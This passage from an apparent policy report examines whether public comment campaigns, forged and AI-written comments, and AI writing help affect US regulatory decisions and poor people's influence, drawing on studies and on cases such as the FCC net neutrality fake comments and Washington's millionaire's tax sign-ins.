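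This account is the officials' own recollection, and the register was unusually popular. But it suggests how the number of comments could matter even if the agency's lawyers ignore it, by changing what elected politicians think they can do without political consequences. Whether poor people gain from this depends on who organises the campaigns and what they ask for.

### Who organises the campaigns

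Judge-Lord (2021), in *Public Pressure Campaigns and Bureaucratic Policymaking*, tried to identify the organisations behind comments on federal rules by looking for copied text, much as plagiarism software does. If 100 or more comments shared a ten-word phrase that did not come from the proposed rule, Judge-Lord treated them as a campaign and traced the text to the group that had supplied it.

The data cover 58 million comments received between 2005 and 2020. That is nearly three times Marcum and Paine's total, probably in part because some agencies publish only one example of a form letter. In every year since 2007, campaigns produced the vast majority of comments.

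According to *Public Pressure*, the chapter on these campaigns, ten organisations mobilised 44 per cent of all the comments and 100 organisations mobilised 75 per cent. Nine of the top ten are environmental groups and the other, CREDO, is a general progressive group. Businesses ran far fewer campaigns. The American Petroleum Institute lobbied on 399 rules but organised a campaign under its own name on only three.

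The groups that mobilise the most comments need staff, mailing lists and donors, even if they are not the richest businesses, and few of them work mainly on poverty. Feeding America, a network of food banks, mobilised 86,793 comments in four campaigns, while the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, mobilised 5.9 million. Poor people may benefit from cleaner air as much as anyone, or more if they live beside a busy road, but the groups that mobilise the most comments decide which rules get attention.

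### Business comments and form letters

In the best-known study of whether comments change rules, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) compared nearly 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 with the changes agencies made between the proposed and final versions. Agencies tended to move rules toward what business commenters wanted, but not toward what other commenters wanted.

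The classic evidence of a business advantage comes from rules that attracted fairly little public attention. Businesses may also have asked for changes that agencies found easier to make. For example, a company can ask for six more months to install a filter, while a resident may ask the agency to close the plant.

Steven Balla and three colleagues (2020) studied 1,049 mass comment campaigns aimed at 22 EPA rulemakings between 2012 and 2017. They checked how often the agency mentioned the campaigns and whether the final rules changed as the campaigns had asked. They compared five features of each rule, such as how many businesses it covered, how strict its standards were and when it took effect. The EPA referred to campaigns in its responses, but less often than to other comments. Its final rules generally did not match what commenters had requested, especially when the requests came from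 campaigns.

The researchers concluded that legal requirements mattered more to the EPA than political pressure. In *Policy Influence*, a chapter on whether campaigns work, Judge-Lord objects to the study's comparison. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, may send a long legal comment listing the changes it wants and also ask its supporters to send a short form letter backing them. If the EPA cites the legal comment and makes the changes, the study counts the legal comment as effective and the form letters as ineffective, even if the agency listened to the lawyers partly because so many people wrote in support.

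Judge-Lord also points out that the 1,049 campaigns are not independent. Usually only two or three coalitions campaign on an EPA rule. If 40 environmental groups ask for the same thing and lose, the study can count that one failure 40 times.

### Whether campaigns help their side win

To avoid these problems, Judge-Lord compared whole coalitions. A team read the comments on a sample of rules, some with mass campaigns and some without, and grouped organisations that asked for the same thing. They then scored each coalition from −2 (the final rule moved in the opposite direction to its request) to 2 (the rule changed mostly as it had asked).

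Two cases show how the scoring works. In 2014, the EPA and the Army Corps of Engineers proposed a rule on which rivers and wetlands the Clean Water Act protects. NRDC sent a 69-page comment asking the agencies to strengthen the rule, and its coalition of 15 environmental groups mobilised about 944,000 comments. The final rule protected some additional waters but kept exemptions for ditches and waste treatment systems, so the coalition scored 1. On an earlier rule about fine particles in the air, a coalition of three environmental groups also scored 1 without mobilising anyone.

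Judge-Lord studied 228 coalitions and found little evidence that public comment campaigns made them more successful. In one model, public interest coalitions that ran a campaign scored about one point lower on success than those that did not. Business-led and other private interest coalitions scored about half a point higher if they ran a campaign, but only 11 of them did, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

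Campaigns probably do not cause public interest groups to lose. These groups also use campaigns to recruit members and donors for later fights, so they may start one even when they have little hope of winning. A business has less reason to pay for a campaign it expects to lose. Much of the gap came from campaigns against rules proposed during Donald Trump's first presidency, when most public interest groups opposed what the agencies were trying to do. Success also depended heavily on agreeing with the agency, as coalitions that supported a proposed rule scored about 1.5 points higher than those that opposed it.

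The study could have missed a real effect of volume, because agencies may soften a proposal before publishing it if they expect a campaign, and the scores mostly measure changes made afterwards. The evidence on Congress is weaker than the chapter's summary suggests. Judge-Lord writes that coalitions did better when more members of Congress supported them, but in the main model each extra member raised a coalition's score by only about 0.01 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

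Campaigns that fail to change a rule's text might still delay the rule. An earlier study by Stuart Shapiro examined whether rules with more comments took longer to finish, but it covered only nine rules, too few to establish a general pattern.

### Wealthy organisations and small investors

*Inequality in Administrative Democracy*, by Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, found that wealthier organisations were more likely to take part in lobbying on financial rules and had more success in changing them. The study collected more than 260,000 comments on rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the law that tightened financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, and identified over 6,000 organisations that had lobbied on those rules. It measured wealth directly. Studies that compare businesses with public interest groups do not, because some businesses are small and some charities are rich.

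This is stronger evidence of inequality than a count of business comments, because organisations with little money were both less likely to comment and less likely to succeed if they did. However, a wealthy bank may also have had more at stake in financial regulation than a small charity, or have known more about how a rule would work in practice. The finding also concerns organisations' wealth rather than the incomes of the people they represent, and the two can differ, as when a rich foundation argues for poor borrowers.

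Small investors sometimes seem to prevail when an agency drops a proposed rule. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?* describes a study that used a language model to read more than 65,000 letters on 417 rules proposed by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, between 1995 and 2024. Well-resourced commenters' views tended to appear in the text of proposals and final rules, while ordinary investors' views were most likely to match a decision to drop a proposal.

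The ordinary investors may not have caused the SEC to drop those proposals, and people who own shares are rarely among the poorest. But stopping a rule may require less expertise than rewriting it, because people can say a proposal would hurt them without drafting a replacement.

### Citations without changes

An agency can also show that it has considered a comment without acting on it. Alexander Love (2026) examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and compared agencies' citations of comments with changes in the binding text. About two thirds of the citations came with no change to that text. According to the summary of the research in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), agencies often cited comments they were rejecting, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this to protect a rule in court while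 keeping control over its content.

Balla and colleagues found that the EPA cites mass campaigns less often, but this is weak evidence about influence if the agency writes its replies with lawsuits in mind. A trade association's comment may get a long reply because it could lead to a lawsuit. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes organised groups sending enormous comments that seem intended to fill the record with material for later litigation, while individuals mostly send mass comments with little new information.

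The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* found that agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues that commenters raised about rules with large economic effects. Agencies made changes more than half the time when commenters only asked for clearer language, but significantly less often when commenters asked for substantive changes. Comments on the legal basis of a rule drew much more detailed replies than other comments but rarely led to policy changes.

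### Matching comments to single obligations

A rule can run to 200 pages, and an agency may accept one of a commenter's requests while rejecting another. A single score for the whole rule can hide this. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) therefore studies individual obligations, which are binding requirements such as a deadline, an exemption or a duty to report emissions.

They started with 786,197 comments to the EPA from 2010 to 2022 and chose 36 rulemakings for close study, favouring ones that had attracted a lot of attention. These had 70,075 comments that they could analyse. The method had four steps:

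1. Software searched the proposed and final rules for words such as "must" and "shall" to find obligations, and a language model, GPT-5, checked the results.
2. A measure of similarity between texts narrowed down which comments might concern which obligations.
3. A language model judged whether each of those comments really addressed the obligation, and whether it supported it, opposed it or suggested a change.
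4. The software looked for the closest match to each proposed obligation in the final rule and recorded whether the agency had kept the wording, revised it or dropped the obligation.

Suppose a proposed rule requires factories to test their chimneys every month. The comment "test them every week" addresses that obligation, but "I support clean air" does not, even if its sender lives next to a factory. Fan and Yao checked 100 pairs of comments and obligations by hand, and their judgments about which comments addressed which obligations mostly matched the model's results.

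Commenters addressed only 684 of 12,243 proposed obligations (5.6 per cent), and only 168 drew five or more commenters. The EPA revised or dropped 69.0 per cent of those 168, compared with 51.5 per cent of the rest.

That pattern could appear even if comments had no effect, because some rulemakings may both attract more comments and change more for other reasons. Suppose the EPA revises 80 of the 100 obligations in a controversial rule and 40 of the 100 in a quiet one. Commenters heavily address 20 obligations, all in the controversial rule, and the EPA revises 16 of them. Across both rules, the EPA revises 80 per cent of the heavily addressed obligations and only 58 per cent of the others. Yet within the controversial rule it revises 80 per cent of both kinds, so comments make no difference to which obligations it changes.

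Fan and Yao's comparison of obligations within the same rulemaking was inconclusive. The odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for heavily addressed obligations as for the others, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.83 to 2.87. If the EPA revises half of the other obligations in a rule, this means it revises about 61 per cent of the heavily addressed ones, with an interval from about 45 to 74 per cent. The data are therefore consistent with a slight negative effect, no effect or a large positive one.

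Form letters do not explain the overall gap. About a third of the comments that addressed an obligation were nearly identical to others, but when Fan and Yao counted each group of form letters once, the gap grew from 17.5 to 21 percentage points. The gap was 35 points for rules proposed in 2010–2012 but reversed for those proposed in 2019–2022, though the later period includes only four rulemakings.

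Even a clear link between comments and revisions within rulemakings would not show that commenters got what they wanted. Fan and Yao recorded whether an obligation changed, and a change can go against the people who asked for one. The EPA revised 62.3 per cent of obligations that at least one commenter opposed and 68.3 per cent of those that at least one supported, a difference that could be due to chance. If agencies counted comments as votes, they should have revised the opposed obligations more often. Heavy commenting also cannot explain most revisions, because the EPA revised or dropped about 6,200 obligations that fewer than five commenters had addressed and only 116 that five or more had.

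### Inequality before anyone comments

Fan and Yao conclude that inequality arises mostly before an agency responds. To make a comment that can change what a rule requires, a person has to know that the rule exists, find the relevant sentence, work out its effect and propose something better before the deadline. A power company can pay a lawyer to read a 200-page rule. A cleaner who lives near the power station may only know that the air smells bad, and the form letter she receives may not mention that the rule exempts that kind of plant.

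This fits a survey cited by Tran and colleagues, in which 115 former EPA regulators said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. It also suggests that making comments easier to send will do little for people who cannot tell which sentence of a proposed rule to object to. Fan and Yao propose that community groups use tools like theirs to help people find the deadlines, limits and exemptions that affect them.

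Their evidence for this conclusion is indirect, though. They did not measure commenters' incomes or ability to read a regulation, and their comparisons within rulemakings were too imprecise to rule out that the EPA also favours some commenters over others.

The sample probably also misses many of the most expert comments. Judge-Lord found that sophisticated organisations almost always send their comments as attached files. More than half of all comments to the EPA consisted only of an attached file, but just 1,634 of the 70,075 comments that Fan and Yao analysed came from attachments. If the missing attachments addressed obligations that seem to have attracted no comments, the 5.6 per cent figure is too low, and organisations may have had more influence than the study could detect.

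One of Fan and Yao's results seems to favour individuals. Among heavily addressed obligations, organisations made up most of the commenters on 13 of the 15 that the EPA only edited, but on 57 of the 100 that it changed in substance. Regulations.gov leaves organisations' names out of its bulk data, so Fan and Yao had to guess from each comment's title who had sent it. With a stricter method, organisations were the majority on only four obligations in total, too few to compare.

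### Who speaks for poor people

Even perfect data on organisations and individuals would not show whether poor people had influence. If an agency followed a food bank's comment on school meals and ignored a retired executive's comment on a tax rule, a study comparing organisations with individuals would record a bias towards organisations.

Poor people may have more influence through a group than by writing alone, because a group can hire someone to read the rule and may still exist when the next one is proposed. Groups with little money can also join larger coalitions. The Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* describes research by Maraam Dwidar, who found that agencies respond more to coalitions of varied organisations. Civil society groups can also supply better evidence than businesses. Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 comments on AI policy and found that civil society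 groups cited more research and legal sources than businesses did in comments of the same length.

But it can be hard to tell who speaks for poor people. In 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed limits on payday loans, which are small, expensive loans that many borrowers take out because they have no savings. Consumer groups argued that the loans trapped people in debt, while lenders argued that the limits would leave people with nowhere to borrow. One lender, Axcess Financial, mobilised 695,580 comments, some of them handwritten. That was about eight times as many as Feeding America mobilised in all four of its campaigns. Judge-Lord found that the lenders' coalition had moderate success in weakening the rule but did not stop it. Some signers may have been poor borrowers who wanted to keep the loans, so the number of comments doesn't show which side represented poor people.

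### Two food-stamp proposals

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), usually called food stamps, helps low-income Americans buy food. In 2019 the US Department of Agriculture proposed two rules that would have cut the number of recipients. Anti-hunger groups ran a campaign called Hands Off SNAP, which Prasad's *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns?* gives as an example of how organisations encourage people to comment. Each proposal attracted more than 100,000 comments, most of them opposed.

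The eligibility proposal, published in July 2019, would have limited states' freedom to give food stamps to households that already qualified for certain other benefits. The department estimated that about 3.1 million people would lose food stamps, but it left out the effect on free school meals, for which children in those households often qualify automatically. After Democrats in Congress objected, the department published an estimate that up to 982,000 children could lose automatic enrolment, and it reopened the comment period. It never issued a final rule, and the Biden administration withdrew the proposal in June 2021.

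Opponents got what they wanted, as ordinary investors sometimes did when the SEC dropped a rule. The comments may have helped by giving officials more objections to answer, which could have delayed the rule until after the 2020 election. But the pandemic had also made cutting food aid harder to defend, and the new administration would probably have opposed the proposal anyway.

The other proposal limited states' power to waive a work requirement for adults without children or disabilities. The department finalised it in December 2019 despite the comments, and estimated that 688,000 people would lose food stamps. In October 2020 a federal judge struck it down after a group of states and others sued, finding among other things that the department had not properly considered the consequences. Some of the 100,000 commenters had warned about those consequences, but it took the lawsuit to stop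 the rule.

Nobody knows how many commenters on either proposal were on food stamps, because the comment form has no question about it. Some commenters probably signed out of concern for others, and many people who stood to lose food stamps may never have heard that they could comment.

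## Manufactured support and whether officials can detect it

The Department of Agriculture could not tell which of the people commenting on its food-stamp proposals were poor. Officials often cannot even tell whether the person named on a message sent it. The tools that let a tenant complain for free also let a company send thousands of messages in other people's names. If officials respond by trusting strangers less, a poor person who writes without an organisation's backing may get less attention than before.

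### AI writing, forged names and hidden sponsors

News stories about "fake" or "AI-generated" comments often confuse three separate questions, which are whether software wrote the text, whether the named person approved it, and whether a sponsor is hiding its involvement. Four hypothetical messages illustrate the differences.

| Message | Software wrote it? | Named person approved it? | Hidden sponsor? |
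|---|---|---|---|
| A tenant's complaint about mould, drafted by a chatbot | Yes | Yes | No |
| A handwritten letter sent in a stranger's name | No | No | Yes |
| A charity's form email, sent by one of its members | No | Yes | No |
| An email that residents signed, without knowing that a gas company paid for the campaign | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the letter sent in a stranger's name is a forgery. The tenant's complaint is genuine even if a chatbot wrote every word, because the tenant has mould, wants it gone and chose to send the letter. The residents who signed the gas company's email may also believe what it says. But if officials think neighbours organised the campaign, they will overestimate how many people cared enough to act before the company paid someone to contact them.

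Approval can also mean very little. Somebody who ticks a box to enter a prize draw may have agreed to send a comment without reading it.

### Millions of fake comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms in the United States, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies for faster delivery. The FCC received about 22 million comments. In 2021 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported after a long investigation that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

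Broadband for America, a coalition of large internet providers and trade groups, paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced 8.5 million fake comments, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). That is about 50 cents a comment. The coalition hired six lead generators, firms that collect people's contact details for advertisers, to recruit supporters with prizes such as gift cards.

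BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* describes how one advertising company copied the names and contact details of about 1.4 million people from stolen records posted online in 2016. For about 100,000 other comments, the company reused details it had supplied for a different FCC proceeding a year earlier. The industry's campaign also sent Congress about half a million letters, according to Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*.

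Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021) notes that there were also fake comments supporting net neutrality. James's investigators traced most of them to a 19-year-old college student, who used software to submit more than 7.7 million comments under invented names. Neither side needed an AI chatbot to produce its fake comments.

Nobody could tell from the comments alone who had paid for them. Reporters at BuzzFeed News had found the copied names independently, but James's office could also subpoena the companies' records. The report still came out more than three years after the FCC had repealed the rules.

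The penalties were small and fell on the contractors. Three lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million, according to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*. Investigators said the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs, but found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. They also did not find that the companies had broken New York law, according to Law&Crime. A sponsor can therefore benefit from forged comments without ordering them, as long as it doesn't ask how its contractors obtain the comments.

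The same three lead generators had also worked on more than 100 unrelated campaigns and committed fraud in nearly all of them, according to a press release from James's office that the blog 100percentbronx (2021) reposted. Those campaigns produced over a million fake comments on other regulations and 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions.

Internet providers stood to gain from the repeal of the net neutrality rules, but the fake comments probably didn't cause it. The FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, already wanted to end the rules, and the commission's majority agreed with him. The fake comments more clearly harmed the people who submitted the roughly four million other comments, which were outnumbered by more than four to one.

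### Gas appliances in Southern California

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in Orange County and much of the Los Angeles area, voted on fees that would have started at $100 for new gas furnaces and $50 for new gas water heaters. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths and more than 10,000 new cases of asthma.

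The board usually receives a handful of comments on an agenda item. It received tens of thousands of emails on this one, and more than 20,000 of the emails opposing the rules came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" campaign platform. The Los Angeles Times established this from public records in a 2026 story, which Government Technology republished as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

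The republished headline overstates the evidence in two ways. First, AI's role in the campaign is unclear. CiviClick's website offers help writing customised letters, but the company did not answer the newspaper's questions. Second, agency insiders thought the emails "almost certainly" influenced the board, but nobody has shown that they changed a vote. The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five, so two switched votes would have reversed the result. Members were also under other pressure. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue, an appeals court had already struck down a gas ban in Berkeley, and almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. About 250 people joined the meeting, and many of the opponents there were worried about the cost.

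The sponsor also remains unknown. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign but would not say who paid for it. Klink is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company (SoCalGas). SoCalGas openly opposed the rules, and Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* describes a "fierce campaign" by a coalition that included the company. SoCalGas had an obvious interest in people continuing to buy gas appliances, but that doesn't show that it paid for the emails.

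Poor residents had reasons to take either side. Higher appliance prices would have hurt a low-income homeowner with a broken boiler, and landlords might have passed the cost on to tenants, but children in the same homes breathe the polluted air. Nobody can tell from the emails which concern mattered more to poor people, because the district does not know how many of the named senders had agreed to them. Environmental campaigners have asked California prosecutors to investigate, according to Canary Media.

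### A tax on millionaires in Washington State

Washington State's legislature has an online form on which anyone can register for or against a bill before a hearing. Registering takes a few clicks and spares people a trip to the state capital, which helps a warehouse worker who can't take a day off. In February 2026, the House was considering a 9.9 per cent tax on personal income above $1 million. The day before the hearing, the form showed more than 100,000 names against the tax and fewer than 10,000 for it or neutral, according to KUOW's *Supporters claim fraudulent sign-ins made Washington's proposed 'millionaire's tax' look unpopular* (2026).

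Some names on the list of opponents belonged to well-known supporters, including Victoria Hunt, a state senator who co-sponsored the bill, and a union official whose entry arrived at 4:32 a.m. The Spokesman-Review's *State senator, former congressman among those who allege fraudulent opposition* (2026) reports that Invest in Washington Now, a group campaigning for the tax, confirmed more than 100 forged entries. The group also counted at least 22,251 duplicates for the House hearing. The committee's chair, April Berg, put the number at over 19,000, according to the Everett Post.

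People with incomes above $1 million stood to gain if the bill failed, but nobody has shown who made the forged entries. Republicans organised opposition openly, and the Washington State Senate Republicans' *NEWSFLASH* lists the 100,000 sign-ins among the party's successes. *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments* (Wilson, 2026) describes the campaign as apparently the first driven by an AI-backed system. If so, the AI was probably not needed for writing, because a sign-in requires little more than a name, an address and a position.

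The forgeries don't explain most of the opposition in the count. Subtracting all 22,251 duplicates from the opponents' total still leaves nearly 80,000 names, about eight times as many as the other side had. But KUOW points out that sign-ins mainly show how well groups can organise people. It also reports that polls suggested the tax could be popular, although the state's voters had rejected income taxes ten times.

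The House approved the tax after more than 24 hours of debate, according to the Bellevue Chamber's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), so the sign-ins, real or forged, did not stop it. But the forgeries undermined trust in sign-ins. In Washington State House Democrats' *Finance Chair April Berg on Public Comment Manipulation on the Millionaire's Tax* (2026), Berg told the people responsible that they had "called into question every sign in on this bill." That includes sign-ins from people who had no other practical way to take part.

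### Dead people's support for a retirement rule

In March 2026 the US Labor Department proposed a rule that would legally protect employers when they add private equity, cryptocurrency and similar investments to their 401(k) retirement plans. Private investment firms stood to gain access to the accounts of 118 million people, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Labor Department’s Proposed 401(k) Rule Protects Private Equity, Not Retirees* (2026).

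Axios' *Trump rule for private equity in 401(k)s gets 40k comments* (2026) reported that the department received nearly 40,000 comments. In August, Bloomberg found that close to 12,000 of them, the vast majority of those in favour, followed five templates. According to The New Republic's *Top Trump Priority Sees Wave of Support. There’s Just One Catch*, these comments all arrived between 29 April and 5 May, with identical punctuation and line breaks within each template and no email addresses, home towns or signatures. One bore the name of a woman who had died the previous December, and another the name of a former diplomat who had died in 2024. The 30,000 or so opposing comments arrived throughout the nine-week comment period, and almost all varied in wording and included the senders' details.

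Form letters are legitimate if the people named on them agreed to send them, so the use of templates doesn't prove forgery. But some of the comments were forged, because the people named on them were dead. Bloomberg discovered this by trying to contact dozens of the people named. Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026) reports that in five cases the named person or a relative said the comment was not genuine. Five denials can't establish that all 12,000 comments were forged, though the missing details make it hard to believe that most were ordinary form letters. Bloomberg also contacted more than two dozen firms and groups that had supported the rule, and none reported knowing anything about who was behind the campaign.

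401(k) Specialist's *Fake News Hits Fiduciary Fight* describes a Wall Street Journal investigation that found fake comments criticising an earlier department rule on conflicts of interest in retirement advice.

The Labor Department finalised the new rule on 8 December 2026 (Almazora, 2026, *DOL finalizes 401(k) rule easing path to private market investments*). The fake support was probably unnecessary, because President Trump had ordered the change and his administration treated it as a priority. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the department considers the substance of comments, not who sent them or how many people did. If so, the forgeries did not help their sponsor, and opponents gained no influence from numbering 30,000.

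### A comment count that anyone could raise

A campaign can be made to look bigger without fake comments, as the inflated count on the 2026 federal grants proposal showed. Marcum and Haddad exposed the problem in an analysis covered by Science.

The counter on Regulations.gov made the response to the White House grantmaking proposal look about three times as large as it was. Opponents had the most to gain from the inflated count. Rutgers Bloustein School's *Flood of comments on White House grantmaking overhaul is largely negative* (2026) describes an analysis in which about 95 per cent of comments opposed the proposal and 1 per cent supported it. But nobody has identified who inflated the count, and most of the opposition was real. Officials can count the comments themselves, so the false number was more likely to mislead journalists and their readers than the agency.

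Marcum and Haddad later checked a random sample of 300 other proposals and found that most counts of comments received roughly matched the number posted. One exception was a maintenance order for a single model of Airbus aircraft, which showed 656,575 comments received and four posted. A gap isn't always suspicious, though, because some agencies post one copy of a form letter to represent thousands. The website's operator has fixed the counter but has not corrected the old counts.

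### Looking for copied text

The simplest way to find a campaign is to look for shared wording, as Judge-Lord did with ten-word phrases. This works well on form letters and would easily group the retirement comments into their five templates. But shared wording alone doesn't show whether comments are forged, because a food bank's members are as likely as a forger to send identical text.

AI makes it harder to detect duplicate comments. A campaign can ask a language model for 5,000 versions of one letter, each with different wording and invented details about the writer's family. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in July 2026 that AI-generated comments were making it harder for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, to identify duplicates.

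Software can compare meaning instead of wording, which would catch many of the rewritten letters. But it would also group letters from people who independently complain about the same thing. If 50 tenants in one damp block each write about mould, a leaking roof and a landlord who doesn't call back, their letters will mean nearly the same thing, and an official could mistake them for a campaign.

Searching for repeated names has similar limits. In Washington State, nearly 200 people contacted Berg about the sign-ins, and her staff then found duplicates with a simple text search, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *WA lawmakers review duplicate sign-ons on millionaires tax bill*. Some duplicates may come from people who clicked twice because they weren't sure the form had worked, or from different people with the same name. The search also misses forgers who use each stolen name only once.

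### Looking at timing

Messages that arrive at odd hours or in sudden bursts can also suggest coordination. Supporters of the Washington tax pointed to duplicate names arriving within seconds of each other, according to GeekWire. The Advocate reported that comments supporting a proposed change to a federal gun-purchase form rose from 5.1 per cent of submissions to 54 per cent within 72 hours. A bot could have caused that jump, but so could a large organisation emailing its members.

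Unmitigated Risk's *The Data Doesn’t Support the Narrative* (2026), a blogger's analysis of 123,289 Washington sign-ins, shows how hard such patterns are to interpret. The most suspicious batch favoured the tax. It consisted of 934 sign-ins that arrived between 1 and 6 a.m. on 20 February, at a steady rate of almost 190 an hour. No name appeared twice in the batch, although the blogger expected about 60 repeats. Only 13.6 per cent of the names also appeared in the daytime records, compared with an expected 86 per cent.

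Both expectations are doubtful. Most people have no reason to sign in more than once, so a real person who signed in at 3 a.m. would usually be missing from the daytime records. The opponents' overnight sign-ins failed the same test. The expected 60 repeats assumed that names came from a small pool, roughly equal to the number of the tax's registered supporters. The blogger acknowledged that the result would not hold if the pool contained 200,000 to 300,000 names, which is plausible in a state of about eight million people. With 250,000 equally common names, 934 unrelated people would produce only about two repeats, and finding none would not be unusual.

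The burst in the middle of the night is still odd, but the analysis is more convincing about the overall margin. After the blogger removed every name that appeared only overnight, about 90,000 opponents and 9,100 supporters remained.

The legislature's form also included a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated submissions. According to the blogger, firms that pay people to solve these puzzles charge $1 to $3 per 1,000 submissions. Getting 20,000 sign-ins past the CAPTCHA would therefore cost $20 to $60, a trivial amount for a sponsor with millions at stake.

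### Asking the people named

Officials can find out whether someone approved a message by asking them. The Southern California air district's cybersecurity team tried this with a small number of the people named on the appliance emails. Of the five who replied, two confirmed they had sent a message and three knew nothing about it.

Three of the five replies were denials, but the district said it had too few replies to draw a conclusion. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share of unauthorised messages could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. They probably weren't random, since someone who discovers that a stranger has used their name has more reason to reply than someone who remembers sending the email.

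To estimate the share to within about five percentage points, the district would need roughly 400 replies, so staff would have to contact 4,000 people if one in ten answered. Few offices would do that before a vote, and reaching people is even harder when comments have no contact details. Many of the people Bloomberg tried to reach about the retirement rule had names unusual enough to identify through public records, but someone named John Smith would be much harder to find. Legislators could check identities before accepting a message, though that would create a new obstacle for genuine senders.

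### What legislators noticed in 2020

A 2020 experiment, run before ChatGPT's release, offers some evidence on whether politicians can tell AI-written letters from human ones. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, sent 32,398 emails to 7,132 American state legislators. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, wrote some of the emails, and students wrote others. The emails covered six issues, including gun control, health care and education, and the researchers randomly chose which legislators received which kind.

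Legislators replied to 17.3 per cent of the human-written emails and 15.4 per cent of the AI-written ones. The difference was unlikely to be due to chance, but it was small, and the two rates were almost identical on gun control and health care.

The experiment measured how often legislators replied, so it can't show whether they believed the emails or would have voted differently because of them. An aide who sends every constituent a standard answer would reply at the same rate to emails written by GPT-3 and by people. GPT-3 is also far weaker than today's models. Its emails were probably easier to identify as machine-written than today's would be, but legislators in 2020 had less reason to suspect them.

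### What AI detectors can and cannot show

Officials can use a detector, software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text, instead of relying on their own judgement. When most comments are human-written, even an accurate detector can wrongly flag many of them as machine-written.

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 comments, 500 of them AI-written, and uses a detector that flags 90 per cent of AI-written comments and 1 per cent of human-written ones. It would flag 450 AI-written comments and 95 human-written ones, so about one flagged comment in six would be human-written. If only 50 of the 10,000 comments were AI-written, the detector would flag 45 of them and about 100 human-written ones, so more than two thirds of the flagged comments would be human-written.

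A detector also can't tell whether the named person approved the text. Suppose 400 of the 500 AI-written comments came from real people who used a chatbot to say what they meant, and the other 100 were forgeries. An agency that discarded all 545 flagged comments would throw out 455 genuine ones and 90 forgeries, or about five genuine comments for each forgery. It would also keep forgeries that people wrote, including a template that someone pasted under a million stolen names.

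For a poor person who needs help with writing, that could be worse than having no detector. The detector would flag the tenant's complaint about mould but miss a message that a consultant wrote unaided and sent under a dead woman's name.

### How many comments AI has written

There is no reliable national estimate of how many public comments AI has written, and the evidence depends heavily on which comments researchers examine. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* used a detector called Pangram on all 144 comments in two FCC proceedings, one on replacing old telephone networks and the other on rules for satellites. Pangram classified 131 comments (91 per cent) as fully human-written and only two as fully AI-written.

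Even those two may be false alarms. At the 1 per cent rate in the example above, a detector would flag one or two of 144 human-written comments. The detector could also have missed AI text that someone had edited.

One satellite company's filing shows how people may use AI in expert comments. Pangram found almost no sign of AI in the sections on the company's background, foreign ownership and financial guarantees. Most sections scored above 50 per cent on its scale from about halfway through, where the more routine arguments and numbered proposals began. Lawyers seem to have written the part that required knowledge of the company and used AI for much of the rest. The institute's own post is a clearer case of approved AI writing. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote all of it from a researcher's prompts, and the post discloses this at the start.

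These proceedings mostly attracted companies, trade associations and advocacy groups, which already employ people to write comments. The institute noted that AI is more likely to appear where organisers want large numbers of comments. The institute's results therefore don't contradict GAO's finding that AI-generated comments are a growing problem for the IRS, which sometimes receives tens of thousands of comments on a proposal. A 2023 proposal on digital assets drew more than 44,000, according to CFO Brew.

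GAO found that AI causes difficulty for staff, but it did not establish what share of tax comments AI wrote or how many were forgeries. It also found that the IRS had no policy for handling mass comments or comments written with AI help. The IRS is considering using AI to analyse comments, and its lawyers are examining whether this would meet the legal requirements for reviewing them.

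## Whether AI writing help gets poorer people a better hearing

AI writing help can improve poor people's chances only if they use it and the people reading their messages respond to better writing. The best evidence on both comes from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which forwards Americans' complaints about banks, lenders and credit bureaus to those companies. A company must answer each complaint, and the CFPB publishes whether it gave any relief, such as a refund or a corrected credit report.

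### Who uses AI to complain

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated how much of the text in 687,241 of these complaints came from AI. By August 2024 the figure was about 18 per cent. In areas with a smaller share of graduates than usual for their state, it was 19.9 per cent, compared with 17.4 per cent elsewhere. That small gap is notable because new technology has usually spread first among better-educated people. However, the AI share was 18.2 per cent in highly urban areas and only 10.9 per cent in the rest.

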